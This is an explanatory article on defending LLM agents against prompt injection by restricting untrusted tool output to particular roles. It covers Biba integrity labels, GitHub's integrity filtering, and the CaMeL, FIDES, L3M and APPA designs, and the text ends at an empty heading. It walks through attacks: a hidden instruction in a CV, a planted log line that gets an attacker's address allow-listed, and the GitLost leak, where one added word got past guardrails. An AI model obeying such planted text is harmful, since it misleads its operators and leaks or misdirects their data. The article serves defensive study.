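# Restricting untrusted tool output to particular roles in LLM agent systems

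## Tool output, agent roles and trust labels

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or sending an email, and ordinary software components called tools carry them out. Tool output is anything a tool returns to the agent, such as a web page, a log line, a database row or an error message. Larger systems split the work among roles, which are parts of the system with their own tasks, inputs and permissions. Each role is usually a separate model call, so one can plan while another reads documents.

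Tool output is untrusted when someone the system's owner has no reason to trust may have written or altered it. Rules that restrict such output to particular roles are meant to keep it away from places where it could do the most damage, but the roles that cannot read it have less information to work with. Researchers have built and tested parts of such rules, but no published study appears to have tested end to end a rule that uses cryptographic signatures to determine what each role may read.

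### How tool output reaches the model

A language model does not run tools itself. In Anthropic's documented setup for its Claude models, the developer supplies a description of each tool. When the model selects one, it replies with the tool's name and arguments. The developer's application runs the tool and returns the output with the next request, in a marked block inside a new "user" message. This is the same type of message that carries the person's own words.

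The model then processes the developer's instructions, the user's request, its own earlier reasoning and the tool output as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words). Tags mark where each part begins, and developers train models to follow the user's text and to treat tool output only as information. Prompt injection is an attack on that training. The attacker places text in data that a model will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate for interview.

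David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the visitor's text as a command. An LLM has no equivalent boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

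Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed the first formal measure of how well a model separates the two. They placed a short request among a prompt's instructions in one run and inside its data in another, then compared the results. In one item, the model has to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the extra request asks for the name of a group of crows. If the request is in the data and the output includes the word "murder", the model has answered the request instead of treating it as part of the passage. None of the models they tested separated instructions from data well. Prompting and fine-tuning either barely helped or made the models less useful.

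Those models date from 2024, but work on newer ones points to a cause. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to predict which tag a piece of text carries from a model's internal activations. They used identical text under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they wrapped text written by real users in tool tags, the classifiers still put the probability of "user" at 76–88% and never put "tool" above 20%. The activations therefore reflected the style of the text more than its tag. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the planted command succeeded 2% of the time when it registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly.

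Ye and colleagues probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. Training also helps somewhat. In another of their tests, all but one of the models obeyed a plain planted command at most 2% of the time. But repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, and anyone can send a public web server a hundred requests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a security firm, cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An attacker who adapted to the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

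Untrusted data can cause harm even if the model never obeys a planted command. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an invoice that carries the attacker's bank account number. The agent follows every step of the user's plan but pays the attacker. The number can also stay in the agent's memory until the user asks for the payment a day later.

### The roles and what a misled model does in each

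A system that handles security incidents might divide its work as follows.

| Role | Task | Harm if planted text misleads it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Decides what the system does next | The system pursues the attacker's aim with every tool it has |
| Reader | Turns documents and pages into facts for other roles | False facts spread in the reader's own wording |
| Executor | Makes the tool calls | The right call goes to the wrong account or machine |
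| Action checker | Approves or blocks other roles' proposed actions | A harmful action passes, or a necessary one stops |
| Log analyst | Works out from records what happened | An intrusion gets an innocent explanation |
| Monitoring role | Watches computers through logs, alerts and measurements | An attack raises no alarm, or false alarms bury the real one |
| Report writer | Writes the account that people read | Managers decide on the basis of a false report |

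Some designs add a quarantined reader, which has no tools and can answer only in a restricted form.

If the action checker is a language model, it shares the vulnerability to injection that it is meant to guard against. Narisetty and colleagues make this point about guardrail models, which screen text for injections.

Research has concentrated on wrong actions, and much less is known about wrong conclusions. Narisetty and colleagues ran planted commands against a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with no defence in place. The commands succeeded in 58% of cases in messaging tasks, 19% in banking tasks and none in office tasks. They attribute the zero to the kind of work, since an agent that was only reading and summarising carried on doing so, while an agent already sending money or messages was easier to divert. This result does not show that analysts and report writers are safe, because the test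 counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the planted action. A summary distorted by planted text would have counted as a safe run. The same preprint lists misleading summaries among the harms that controls on actions do not address. The table's entries for the log analyst and the monitoring role are therefore inferred from what those roles do.

### Untrusted, unsigned and unverified

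Suppose a company's incident-response agents fill all seven roles and draw on three sources. The IT department keeps a signed inventory of the company's machines. The web server keeps a log that includes text typed by visitors. An outside group publishes an unsigned threat feed, which is a list of suspicious internet addresses.

The visitors' text in the log is *untrusted* because anyone may have written it. It would stay untrusted even if the web server signed every log file, since the signature would identify the server but not the visitor.

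The threat feed is *unsigned*, meaning it carries no valid cryptographic signature that ties it to a known producer. The people who compile it may well be careful, but the company has no cryptographic proof that the file it received is the file they sent.

*Unverified* describes data that nobody has checked by any accepted method, whether a signature, human approval or independent confirmation. For example, if the feed lists the address 203.0.113.9 as a source of password attacks, that entry is unverified at first. It becomes verified if an employee confirms it from a second source, even though it is still unsigned.

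Research on agents has given little attention to records that would help settle such questions afterwards. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and why, and found that few reported traces protected against tampering.

### Biba's integrity rules

The theory behind trust labels goes back to *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report that K. J. Biba wrote for the US Air Force. Biba addressed sabotage, whereas military computer security at the time dealt with leaks of secrets. One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes. Everyone may read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it because logistics programs depend on it in an emergency, and a single secrecy level cannot express both requirements.

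He therefore gave a separate integrity level, written here as $i$, to every active part of a system (a subject, $s$) and every store of data (an object, $o$). In an agent system the roles are subjects, and tool outputs, plans and stored notes are objects. His strict integrity policy has three rules:

- $s$ may read $o$ only if $i(s) \le i(o)$
- $s$ may write to $o$ only if $i(o) \le i(s)$
- $s_1$ may invoke $s_2$ only if $i(s_2) \le i(s_1)$

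A subject may not read objects below its own level, write to objects above it, or invoke a more privileged subject. Because each subject reads only from its own level or above and writes only to its own level or below, information can never reach an object at a higher level than the one it started in, however many subjects pass it along. Biba acknowledged the drawback that many objects become unreadable to a given subject.

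His low-water-mark policy keeps the other two rules and relaxes the one on reading. The subject may read anything, but its own level then falls to that of the data:

$$i_{\text{new}}(s) = \min\{\,i(s),\ i(o)\,\}$$

The policy still prevents information from moving to a higher integrity level, but Biba complained of its "rather disagreeable behavior". Each read can shrink the set of objects a subject may change, so a program can accidentally lose the access it needs to do its work, and the only remedy is to restart it. For an LLM role, a restart means a fresh context without the text that caused the restriction.

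David C recommends much the same idea for agents, adapting his version from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, an agent that reads email from strangers should not have any tool that one wouldn't give a stranger.

Biba also described a ring policy, which lets a subject read anything without losing its level and restricts only writing and invoking. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, explains that the choice among these policies depends on how much one trusts the program. The ring policy assumes that the program processes any input correctly, which is hard to assume of a language model given the experiments on role tags.

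Roles rarely pass data on unchanged. They merge it, shorten it and draw conclusions, so the labels need a rule for combination. Data derived from several inputs takes the lowest integrity among them:

$$i(d) = \min\{\,i(x_1),\ i(x_2),\ \dots,\ i(x_n)\,\}$$

Suppose the invented company gives its inventory level 2, the threat feed level 1 and the web-server log level 0. A summary that draws on all three gets level 0, even if it uses only one log line. If the levels do not lie on one scale, the summary gets the greatest lower bound instead, which is the highest level at or below those of all the inputs. Biba's levels, for example, combined a rank with a set of subject areas. Merging data ranked "secret" for logistics with data ranked "secret" for budget control gives data that is still ranked "secret" but has no subject area.

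It is hard to know which inputs should count toward the label of a language model's output, because nobody can say for certain which passage shaped which word. The cautious choice is to count the whole context. FIDES, an agent system that Girrens and Wang discuss, does this for its planner. It combines the labels of all the information the planner has seen and checks each tool call against the combined label.

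Under the combination rule, derived data can never rank above its sources. Only someone with the authority to do so can raise a label, through a deliberate step called endorsement. A reference monitor should track the labels. This is ordinary code outside the model that checks every read or action against the policy. If the model tracked the labels itself, text that can sway it could also sway its judgement of that text's label. These checks depend on the first label being right. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if somebody forgot to set its label. Data with a high label can also be wrong, as when the company's signed inventory is out of date.

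### One planted log line

Suppose the invented company uses no labels or restrictions, and someone at 203.0.113.9 is guessing passwords on its payments server. Every web request includes a field that names the visitor's browser, and the visitor can put any text in it. In one request, the field contains what looks like an internal notice that the security team is running an approved test from 203.0.113.9 and that the address should stay on the firewall's allow list until Friday. The web server copies the field into its log.

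The monitoring role picks up the burst of failed logins together with the notice and files the alert as low priority. The log analyst, whose job is to explain the burst, writes that the failed logins come from an approved security test. The notice has most of its effect at this step, because the analyst's summary turns a visitor's text, which a planner might have ignored in the raw log, into a finding.

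Meanwhile the reader has extracted the threat feed's entry on the same address, so the planner has two accounts of it. The planner checks the signed inventory, which confirms that the payments server exists but contains nothing about tests. The planner accepts the analyst's account, which also seems to explain the feed entry, since a tester's address might well end up on such a list. It proposes to put the address on the allow list and close the alert. The action checker looks in the log for evidence of permission, finds the notice and approves. The executor makes a correct call to the correct firewall, and the report writer tells management that an approved test took place and there was no incident.

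By then the approved test appears in the alert, the summary, the plan, the approval and the report. All five mentions come from one line that a visitor typed, so the repetition isn't independent confirmation, even though it looks like it. Under the combination rule, each would have carried level 0.

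## The first view: each role gets a minimum trust level

The planted log line caused damage because many roles read it, one after another, either in the log or in another role's summary. On the first view, most of those roles should never have received it. Each role has an integrity floor, the lowest integrity label it may read, and ordinary code removes anything below that floor before it reaches the model. Roles that have the power to change more have higher floors.

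GitHub has built this into Agentic Workflows, a product that runs coding agents on jobs such as sorting bug reports and updating documentation. It entered public preview on 11 June 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

### Why filter before a role reads

A minimum trust level can block an attack without recognising it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, an undated post by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes how attackers get past filters that look for suspicious text. They reword the instruction, split it across several fields or surround it with harmless material. If maintainers tighten the filter in response, it starts to block legitimate comments. A minimum trust level ignores the wording, so if a stranger's comments rank below it, they stay blocked however many times the stranger rewrites them.

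Microsoft recommends fixed labels for a similar reason. It tells designers to assume that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker. A check in ordinary code still works when the model gets something wrong.

Minimum trust levels also protect an agent's conclusions, which may be their biggest advantage over controls on actions. A report-writing agent can't repeat a visitor's false claim if it never receives the claim or any summary of it.

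### GitHub's levels and suggested floors

A GitHub repository holds a project's code and the discussion around it. In a public repository, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request), comment on one, or submit a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Maintainers decide which pull requests to merge into the main version. The filter ranks all this material on five levels defined in GitHub's current documentation.

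| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and everything in the main branch, whoever wrote it |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests that don't come from an outside copy of a public repository; everything in private repositories; recognised bots |
| Unapproved | Text by contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, such as text from accounts with no connection to the project |
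| Blocked | Text by users whom the maintainers have blocked |

A workflow can set its floor at any level except "blocked", and blocked text never gets through.

GitHub Next suggests "merged" for agents that review or restructure code, so that they learn only from code that has passed review. It suggests "approved" for documentation agents, because they should rely on people with a formal tie to the project. It suggests "unapproved" for triage agents, which sort and label incoming issues, because they need input from the community.

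GitHub now recommends a floor of "merged" or "approved" for code review. This is odd, since the pull requests that need review are usually still open, and a floor of "merged" would hide them. GitHub also suggests "none" for spam detection, provided that people review the agent's output before applying it.

GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated maintenance, shows how agents with different floors can work together. A triage agent called Repo Assist classifies new issues and pull requests, and the agents that change code wait for its decision. The guide describes Repo Assist as seeing all incoming content but gives it a floor of "unapproved", which would make it miss a bug report from someone with no previous connection to the project.

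If a team sets no floor, GitHub applies "approved" to public repositories and no filter at all to private ones.

### How the gateway checks each item

The filter works through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools. Suppose a documentation agent asks for the comments on an issue:

1. The gateway intercepts the call and gets the comments from GitHub.
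2. A guard, which is code written for one particular data source, labels each comment. GitHub's guard knows, for example, that a collaborator's comment counts as "approved".
3. A reference monitor compares each comment's labels with the agent's.
4. The gateway removes the comments that fail, records each removal and passes the rest to the agent.

Each label is a set of tags. Write $S$ for a set of secrecy tags, which record where data came from, and $I$ for a set of integrity tags. An agent $a$ may read a resource $r$ only if

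$$S(r) \subseteq S(a) \quad\text{and}\quad I(a) \subseteq I(r)$$

and may write to it only if

$$S(a) \subseteq S(r) \quad\text{and}\quad I(r) \subseteq I(a).$$

The integrity conditions are Biba's rules on reading and writing, with sets in place of levels. Suppose the agent's minimum is the set {unapproved, approved}. The monitor accepts a collaborator's comment, which carries both tags, and rejects a contributor's comment, which carries only "unapproved".

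The monitor doesn't interpret tags, so a team that adds another source, such as the project tracker Jira, needs a new guard but can keep the same monitor. Not interpreting tags also makes the monitor simple to check, but it means the monitor will enforce a guard's incorrect label as strictly as a correct one.

The agent sees only the filtered list, so it might report that nobody has complained about a release when the filter has removed every complaint. People can check the gateway's log, which records the tool call, the item's author, the author's relationship to the repository, the item's integrity tags and the reason for each removal. They can also find the runs in which the filter removed something. GitHub Next suggests starting with a minimum of "approved", reviewing what the filter removes and then adjusting the minimum.

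### A comment that gains and loses approval

Maintainers can raise or lower the level of individual items. Take a comment that corrects a project's installation instructions, written by someone who has contributed once before. A documentation agent with a floor of "approved" is going to update those instructions. GitHub Next gives six steps for working out the comment's level:

1. **Author's relationship to the project.** The author is a contributor, so the comment starts at "unapproved".
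2. **Trusted users and bots.** The author isn't on the list, so nothing changes.
3. **Approval labels.** Maintainers can attach a label that raises an item to "approved". Nobody has done so here.
4. **Endorsement reactions.** A maintainer adds a thumbs-up, which raises the comment to "approved". The agent can read it on its next run.
5. **Disapproval reactions.** The next day the maintainer tries the instructions, finds that they don't work and adds a thumbs-down. The thumbs-up is still there, but disapproval wins and caps the comment at "none".
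6. **Blocked users.** The author isn't blocked, so "none" is the final level.

The comment now ranks lower than it did before anyone reacted, and even the triage agent can't read it. But the thumbs-down affects only later reads. If the documentation agent had already copied the instructions into a file and a maintainer had merged the change, the same text would count as "merged", which is a form of endorsement, even though the maintainer may not have known which comment it came from.

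The current rules differ somewhat from those in the post. GitHub now counts reactions only if a team turns them on, and by default only those from accounts ranked "approved" or higher. It has also added refusal labels, which drop an item to "none" even if its author is trusted. GitHub's draft *MCP Gateway Specification* puts the checks for blocked users and refusal labels before any promotion. That sequence doesn't include reactions, so it is unclear what happens to an issue with both a refusal label and a thumbs-up.

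Under the draft specification, the gateway promotes any item that has an approval label, no matter who attached it. But GitHub's guide lists labelling issues as an action that teams can permit agents to take. If planted text caused a triage agent to attach an approval label, the issue would rise to "approved" and could reach the agents that change code. Teams that use approval labels should therefore make sure that their agents can't apply them.

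### Stolen accounts and leaked secrets

GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter fails if someone takes over a maintainer's account, because the attacker's comments still rank as "approved". Other defences then have to limit the damage. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes several, including a firewall that permits only listed connections and a stage that vets everything the agent tries to write.

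There is a smaller gap in the setup steps that run before the agent starts. During these steps, a proxy applies the minimum trust level to GitHub's command-line tool, but it doesn't apply the list of blocked users. A setup step could therefore fetch text from a blocked collaborator, whose comments would rank as "approved" without the block.

Leaks are a bigger problem. GitHub Next states that the system tracks secrecy tags but doesn't yet enforce them. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes GitLost, an attack demonstrated by the security firm Noma. The targeted workflow read public issues, posted public comments and could read the organisation's private repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales and asked for the contents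 of a private repository's README file. The agent posted them publicly. GitHub had guardrails against this, but adding the word "Additionally" to the request got the model past them.

Neither article gives the workflow's integrity floor, so GitLost doesn't show that the filter failed. The default floor, "approved", should have hidden a stranger's issue. Enforced secrecy rules would have stopped the leak no matter who wrote the issue, because an agent with access to the private repository carries that repository's secrecy tag and a public comment does not.

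GitHub Next's statement may be out of date. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the gateway's guide from April, describes a check that accepts writes only from agents with matching secrecy tags. But by default, a workflow may read every repository its access token covers. The guide's setting for that case is a wildcard that accepts any tag, so the check doesn't restrict the agents with the widest access.

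### Labelling tools instead of items

Labelling every item and writing a guard for each source takes work. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes labelling the tools instead. In its system, SAMOS, a developer or administrator separately labels what each tool reads and where it writes as "high" or "low" confidentiality. An MCP gateway tracks a confidentiality level for the whole session and updates it after each tool call.

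His example is an earlier attack on GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository, and one issue contains instructions to collect information about the author from other repositories and publish it. Reading the public issues sets the session to "low". When the agent tries to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the call.

Giving each tool one label is much less work, but it doesn't distinguish a maintainer's comment from a stranger's when the same tool returns both. The example has this problem because its tool for opening files works on both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report each file's confidentiality or splitting it in two.

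SAMOS also leaves the planted text in the model's context. It can stop the agent from opening private files, but not from writing a false summary of the issues. It therefore suits a team that mainly fears leaks, but it doesn't replace an integrity floor. The evidence for it is a single case study. Ntousakis names manual labelling as its main limitation. Girrens and Wang have a similar concern about systems with a separate policy for each tool, because the security of those systems depends on every policy being correct and complete.

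### Floors for the incident-response roles

The invented company could apply the same idea to its own agents, using the levels it has already given its three sources.

Some systems have only two integrity labels, "trusted" and "untrusted". *ifc* (2026), a software package for labelling MCP tool outputs, uses this pair, as does Microsoft's guidance for developers. Microsoft counts internal databases and signed configuration as trusted, and emails, scraped pages and responses from third-party services as untrusted. Under that scheme, the threat feed would get the same label as text typed by a visitor. With three levels, the company can let a role read the feed but not the log.

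| Role | Floor | Signed inventory (2) | Threat feed (1) | Web-server log (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | Reads | Withheld | Withheld |
| Executor | 2 | Reads | Withheld | Withheld |
| Action checker | 2 | Reads | Withheld | Withheld |
| Report writer | 1 | Reads | Reads | Withheld |
| Reader | 0 | Reads | Reads | Reads |
| Log analyst | 0 | Reads | Reads | Reads |
| Monitoring role | 0 | Reads | Reads | Reads |

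With these minimum levels, the visitor's fake notice still misleads the monitoring role and the log analyst. But the alert and the analyst's summary both draw on the log, so the combination rule gives them level 0 and the planner never receives them. The notice therefore doesn't lead the planner to put 203.0.113.9 on the allow list.

It also has no basis for blocking the address, because it has no information that anyone is guessing passwords. The attack continues until an employee looks at the log and endorses a plain statement of fact, such as the number of failed logins from that address.

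### Is the author's standing a good test?

Below the "merged" level, GitHub's ranking depends mostly on who posted a piece of text, which is a poor guide to whether the text is safe. A newcomer may describe a serious bug accurately, while a maintainer may paste in an error message that a stranger wrote, which then ranks as "approved". Private repositories make this worse, since everything in them ranks as "approved". If the company kept its incident notes in one, the visitor's fake notice would get that rank as soon as somebody pasted it there.

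Defenders of minimum trust levels can accept all this and still argue that the levels make attacks harder, even if an author's standing doesn't show that a text is true or harmless. An attacker who could once just post a comment now has to take over an account or get a trusted person to pass the text on. Maintainers can also endorse useful reports from newcomers. This defence works well for newcomers, because their reports are delayed but not lost. It is weaker for copied text, because the person who pastes an error message may not realise that they are endorsing it. It is also unclear how much harder attacks become in practice, as GitHub appears to have published no figures on how many its filter stops.

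Logs are harder still, because the web server writes the file but visitors supply some of the words. A guard for logs could label each field separately. The time and the sender's address, which the server records itself, could get a higher trust level than the browser field, which the visitor fills in. The planner could then learn about the failed logins without reading the fake notice. GitHub's design allows such a guard, but its existing one labels whole issues, comments and commits, so the company would have to build and test its own.

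## The second view: the planner never reads untrusted text

Minimum trust levels kept the fake notice from reaching the invented company's planner, but they also blocked the information that someone was guessing passwords. On the second view, the planner can receive that information as long as it never reads the text it came from. A quarantined reader reads the log and gives the planner either an answer from a short list or a reference to a result that the planner can pass on without opening.

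Defenders of this view single out the planner because it chooses the tools. If an attacker plants an instruction to change the firewall, the reader can't carry it out because it has no tools. Designers can therefore assume that attackers will sometimes control the reader, and can concentrate on what it passes to the planner. The log analyst and the monitoring role can still read everything, but the planner then has to treat their findings as untrusted too.

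### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gave this design its name and its basic parts. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and can't. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

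1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `VAR1` and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show `VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model has handled the email without reading any of it. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the reply is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

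Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would undo the protection.

Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, pointed out another flaw. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the document goes there. The invoice attack that Girrens and Wang describe has the same effect.

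### A reminder for Bob in CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers built a system called CaMeL to fix this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL's planner turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

```
message = get_last_email()
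address = ask_reader("Where can I write to Bob?", message, form="email address")
send_email(to=address, text="See you at the meeting tomorrow")
```

The planner writes the program from the request and the descriptions of the tools, without seeing any email. An interpreter then runs it line by line:

1. The interpreter fetches the email and records where it came from. Every value carries tags of this kind, called capabilities, which can also list who may read it.
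2. The quarantined reader extracts an address from the email. Because the address comes from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
3. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for `send_email`, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies cover the address, the message goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user.

If the email also tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox, the assistant won't do it, because the program has no forwarding step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee more exactly. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

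The policy check is meant to catch a planted address, but it can't catch one that the policy allows. If the policy allows messages to all the user's colleagues, planted text can still redirect Bob's reminder to the wrong colleague. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and users who have to approve too many messages may start approving them without reading them.

### A meeting request in FIDES

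*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that gives the planner more freedom. The planner doesn't need a complete plan at the start. It chooses one tool call at a time and can see any result that wouldn't lower its integrity label. FIDES stores the other results in hidden variables. Labels can differ from field to field, so the planner might see when an email arrived but not what it says.

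In one of their examples, the user asks the assistant to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar.

1. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES stores the untrusted fields in variables and shows the planner only their names.
2. The planner asks a quarantined reader whether the emails contain a meeting request and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer.
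3. FIDES stores the answer in another variable, which the planner opens.
4. If the answer is "true", the planner asks the reader for the event details in the format the calendar needs. It leaves this result closed.
5. The planner passes the closed variable to the calendar tool. FIDES checks the call against its policy and then runs it.

A strict policy would block the last step because by then the planner has read an answer that came from untrusted emails. FIDES avoids this by including the answer's form in its label. The answer in step 3 is labeled both untrusted and Boolean (true or false), so a policy can allow untrusted Booleans and still block untrusted free text. In effect, such a policy endorses every Boolean answer in advance, whether or not it is correct.

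The planner may also open a whole email. The planner's label then drops to "untrusted", and the policies block sensitive tools from that point on, much as under Biba's low-water-mark rule. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text away from the planner only until the planner opens a variable that contains it.

### AgentDojo results from 2025 and after

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, with attacks planted in the data. Costa and colleagues tested agents on its 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, mostly using GPT-4o. With policy checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because nothing stopped FIDES's planner from opening hidden variables and then continuing the task. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

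Those counts come from a manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with the checks on, and the researchers reclassified all three. The cases they excluded across their tests included attacks that changed a text but not what the agent did. Like the test by Narisetty and colleagues, this one provides little evidence about false summaries.

Policy checks also stopped legitimate work. When nobody was attacking, GPT-4o completed these shares of the tasks:

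| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to only 50%. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, widened FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks from 8 to 16 percentage points.

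Many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to prevent. In another banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines. GPT-4o, the planner, decided that a large amount was suspicious and changed the password. The task counted as a success even though the planner had not checked the subject line.

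Costa and colleagues didn't force the reader's answers into a fixed form in these runs, because they found that most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The results are therefore evidence for hidden variables and policy checks, but not for restricted answers.

CaMeL's developers claimed that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Kairos* (2026) reports a later test of CaMeL with its security policies on. For one of the three agent models tested, CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks from 28.3% to 0.4%, but it also cut the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 87.0% to 40.4%.

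AgentDojo may no longer be hard enough for the newest models. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, left it out of their tests partly because frontier models now resist its planted instructions without any defence. The 28.3% in *Kairos* suggests this doesn't hold for every model.

### FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft now includes FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. As of June 2026, the feature was experimental and worked only in Python. Developers turn it on by adding one configuration object. By default, FIDES gives the main model variable names in place of untrusted tool output.

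To use a hidden result, the main model calls a function that sends a question and the chosen variables to a separate model, which has no tools and gets only one turn. The main model can also open a variable directly, which leaves an entry in the audit log. Developers can turn hiding off. The main model then reads everything, and only the checks on its actions remain.

It is unclear how much of the separate model's reply the main model reads. According to Microsoft, the reply is untrusted and goes back into the variable store, but the main model also gets "a summary it can reason over". If that summary is free text, planted instructions could survive in it. Forcing the reply into a fixed form would help, but Microsoft's *Information-flow control* lists the technique for doing so, constrained decoding, only as a future direction.

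The default label for unlabelled tool output is also unclear. Microsoft's documentation says it is "untrusted", whereas Narisetty and colleagues reported the opposite. But the documentation also describes a fallback in which a tool with no declared label takes the combined label of its inputs. A web-search tool that receives a trusted query could then return "trusted" pages, so developers should label such tools explicitly.

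### How much an answer can carry

The form of the reader's answer limits what an attacker can get through to the planner. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system for running agents. Its example is an agent that sorts bug reports and needs to know whether a web page describes a new fault in a parser, a program that interprets structured text.

Instead of opening the page itself, the agent calls a small program that fetches the page and gives it to a fresh model with no project files or network access. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" from the model, and returns "unclear" if the model gives any other reply, fails or takes too long. The agent receives only that one word, and the program then discards the model.

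If the reader can choose among $N$ answers and the planner calls it $k$ times, an attacker who controls every answer can pass on at most

$$k \log_2 N \text{ bits}.$$

A call with three possible answers can pass on at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Ten calls can pass on at most about 16 bits, because there are only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sequences of answers. This limit holds only if the planner receives no other information, such as how long each call takes.

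Free text has no useful limit of this kind. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token can carry up to 16.6 bits, more than ten three-way answers combined. A 200-token summary can carry over 3,300 bits, enough for a detailed instruction with an address and a pretext. Shortening the summary reduces this capacity, but even one sentence can contain a command.

Besides carrying few bits, fixed answers can't contain a new instruction, because the designer writes all three before the page is read. The designer can also work out in advance what the planner will do after each one.

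The limit is calculated, and Eisenach and colleagues don't report attacks on the reader. They note that the arrangement helps only if agents use it. An agent that also opens the page directly will still read the planted instruction.

### Temporary readers in APPA

A system can use quarantined readers without giving them a permanent role. In APPA, built by Kravchenko and colleagues, an agent that needs to read something untrusted creates a temporary copy of itself, called a child branch. The child reads the material and returns its findings to the parent, whose context stays clean. The system then discards the child's conversation.

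For example, a support agent may need information from a public issue tracker. Before the child opens the page, the parent specifies fields for the ticket number, severity and affected component. APPA allows true-or-false values, numbers within set limits and choices from fixed lists, but rejects free text.

Several short fields together can still carry a lot of information. If there are 10,000 possible ticket numbers, four severities and eight components, each reply can carry $\log_2(10{,}000 \times 4 \times 8) \approx 18.3$ bits, more than ten of L3M's three-way answers combined. The reply stays untrusted unless the deployer has explicitly decided to trust replies of that form.

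L3M's reader starts empty, but APPA's child inherits the parent's conversation, which may include private data. Discarding the child also doesn't reverse any tool actions it has already taken. Designers therefore have to control the child's tools as well as its replies.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on two benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of simulated corporate tasks with APPA and 56.5% without the child branches, so temporary readers let it do much more work safely.

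They also compared APPA with two versions of FIDES that they configured themselves. On the corporate tasks, attacks succeeded in up to 35% of the FIDES runs. But the policies they wrote for FIDES lacked several rules that the benchmark tested, such as one allowing a document to go only to one exact recipient. The comparison therefore doesn't show that APPA hides untrusted text better.

### Agents that call other agents

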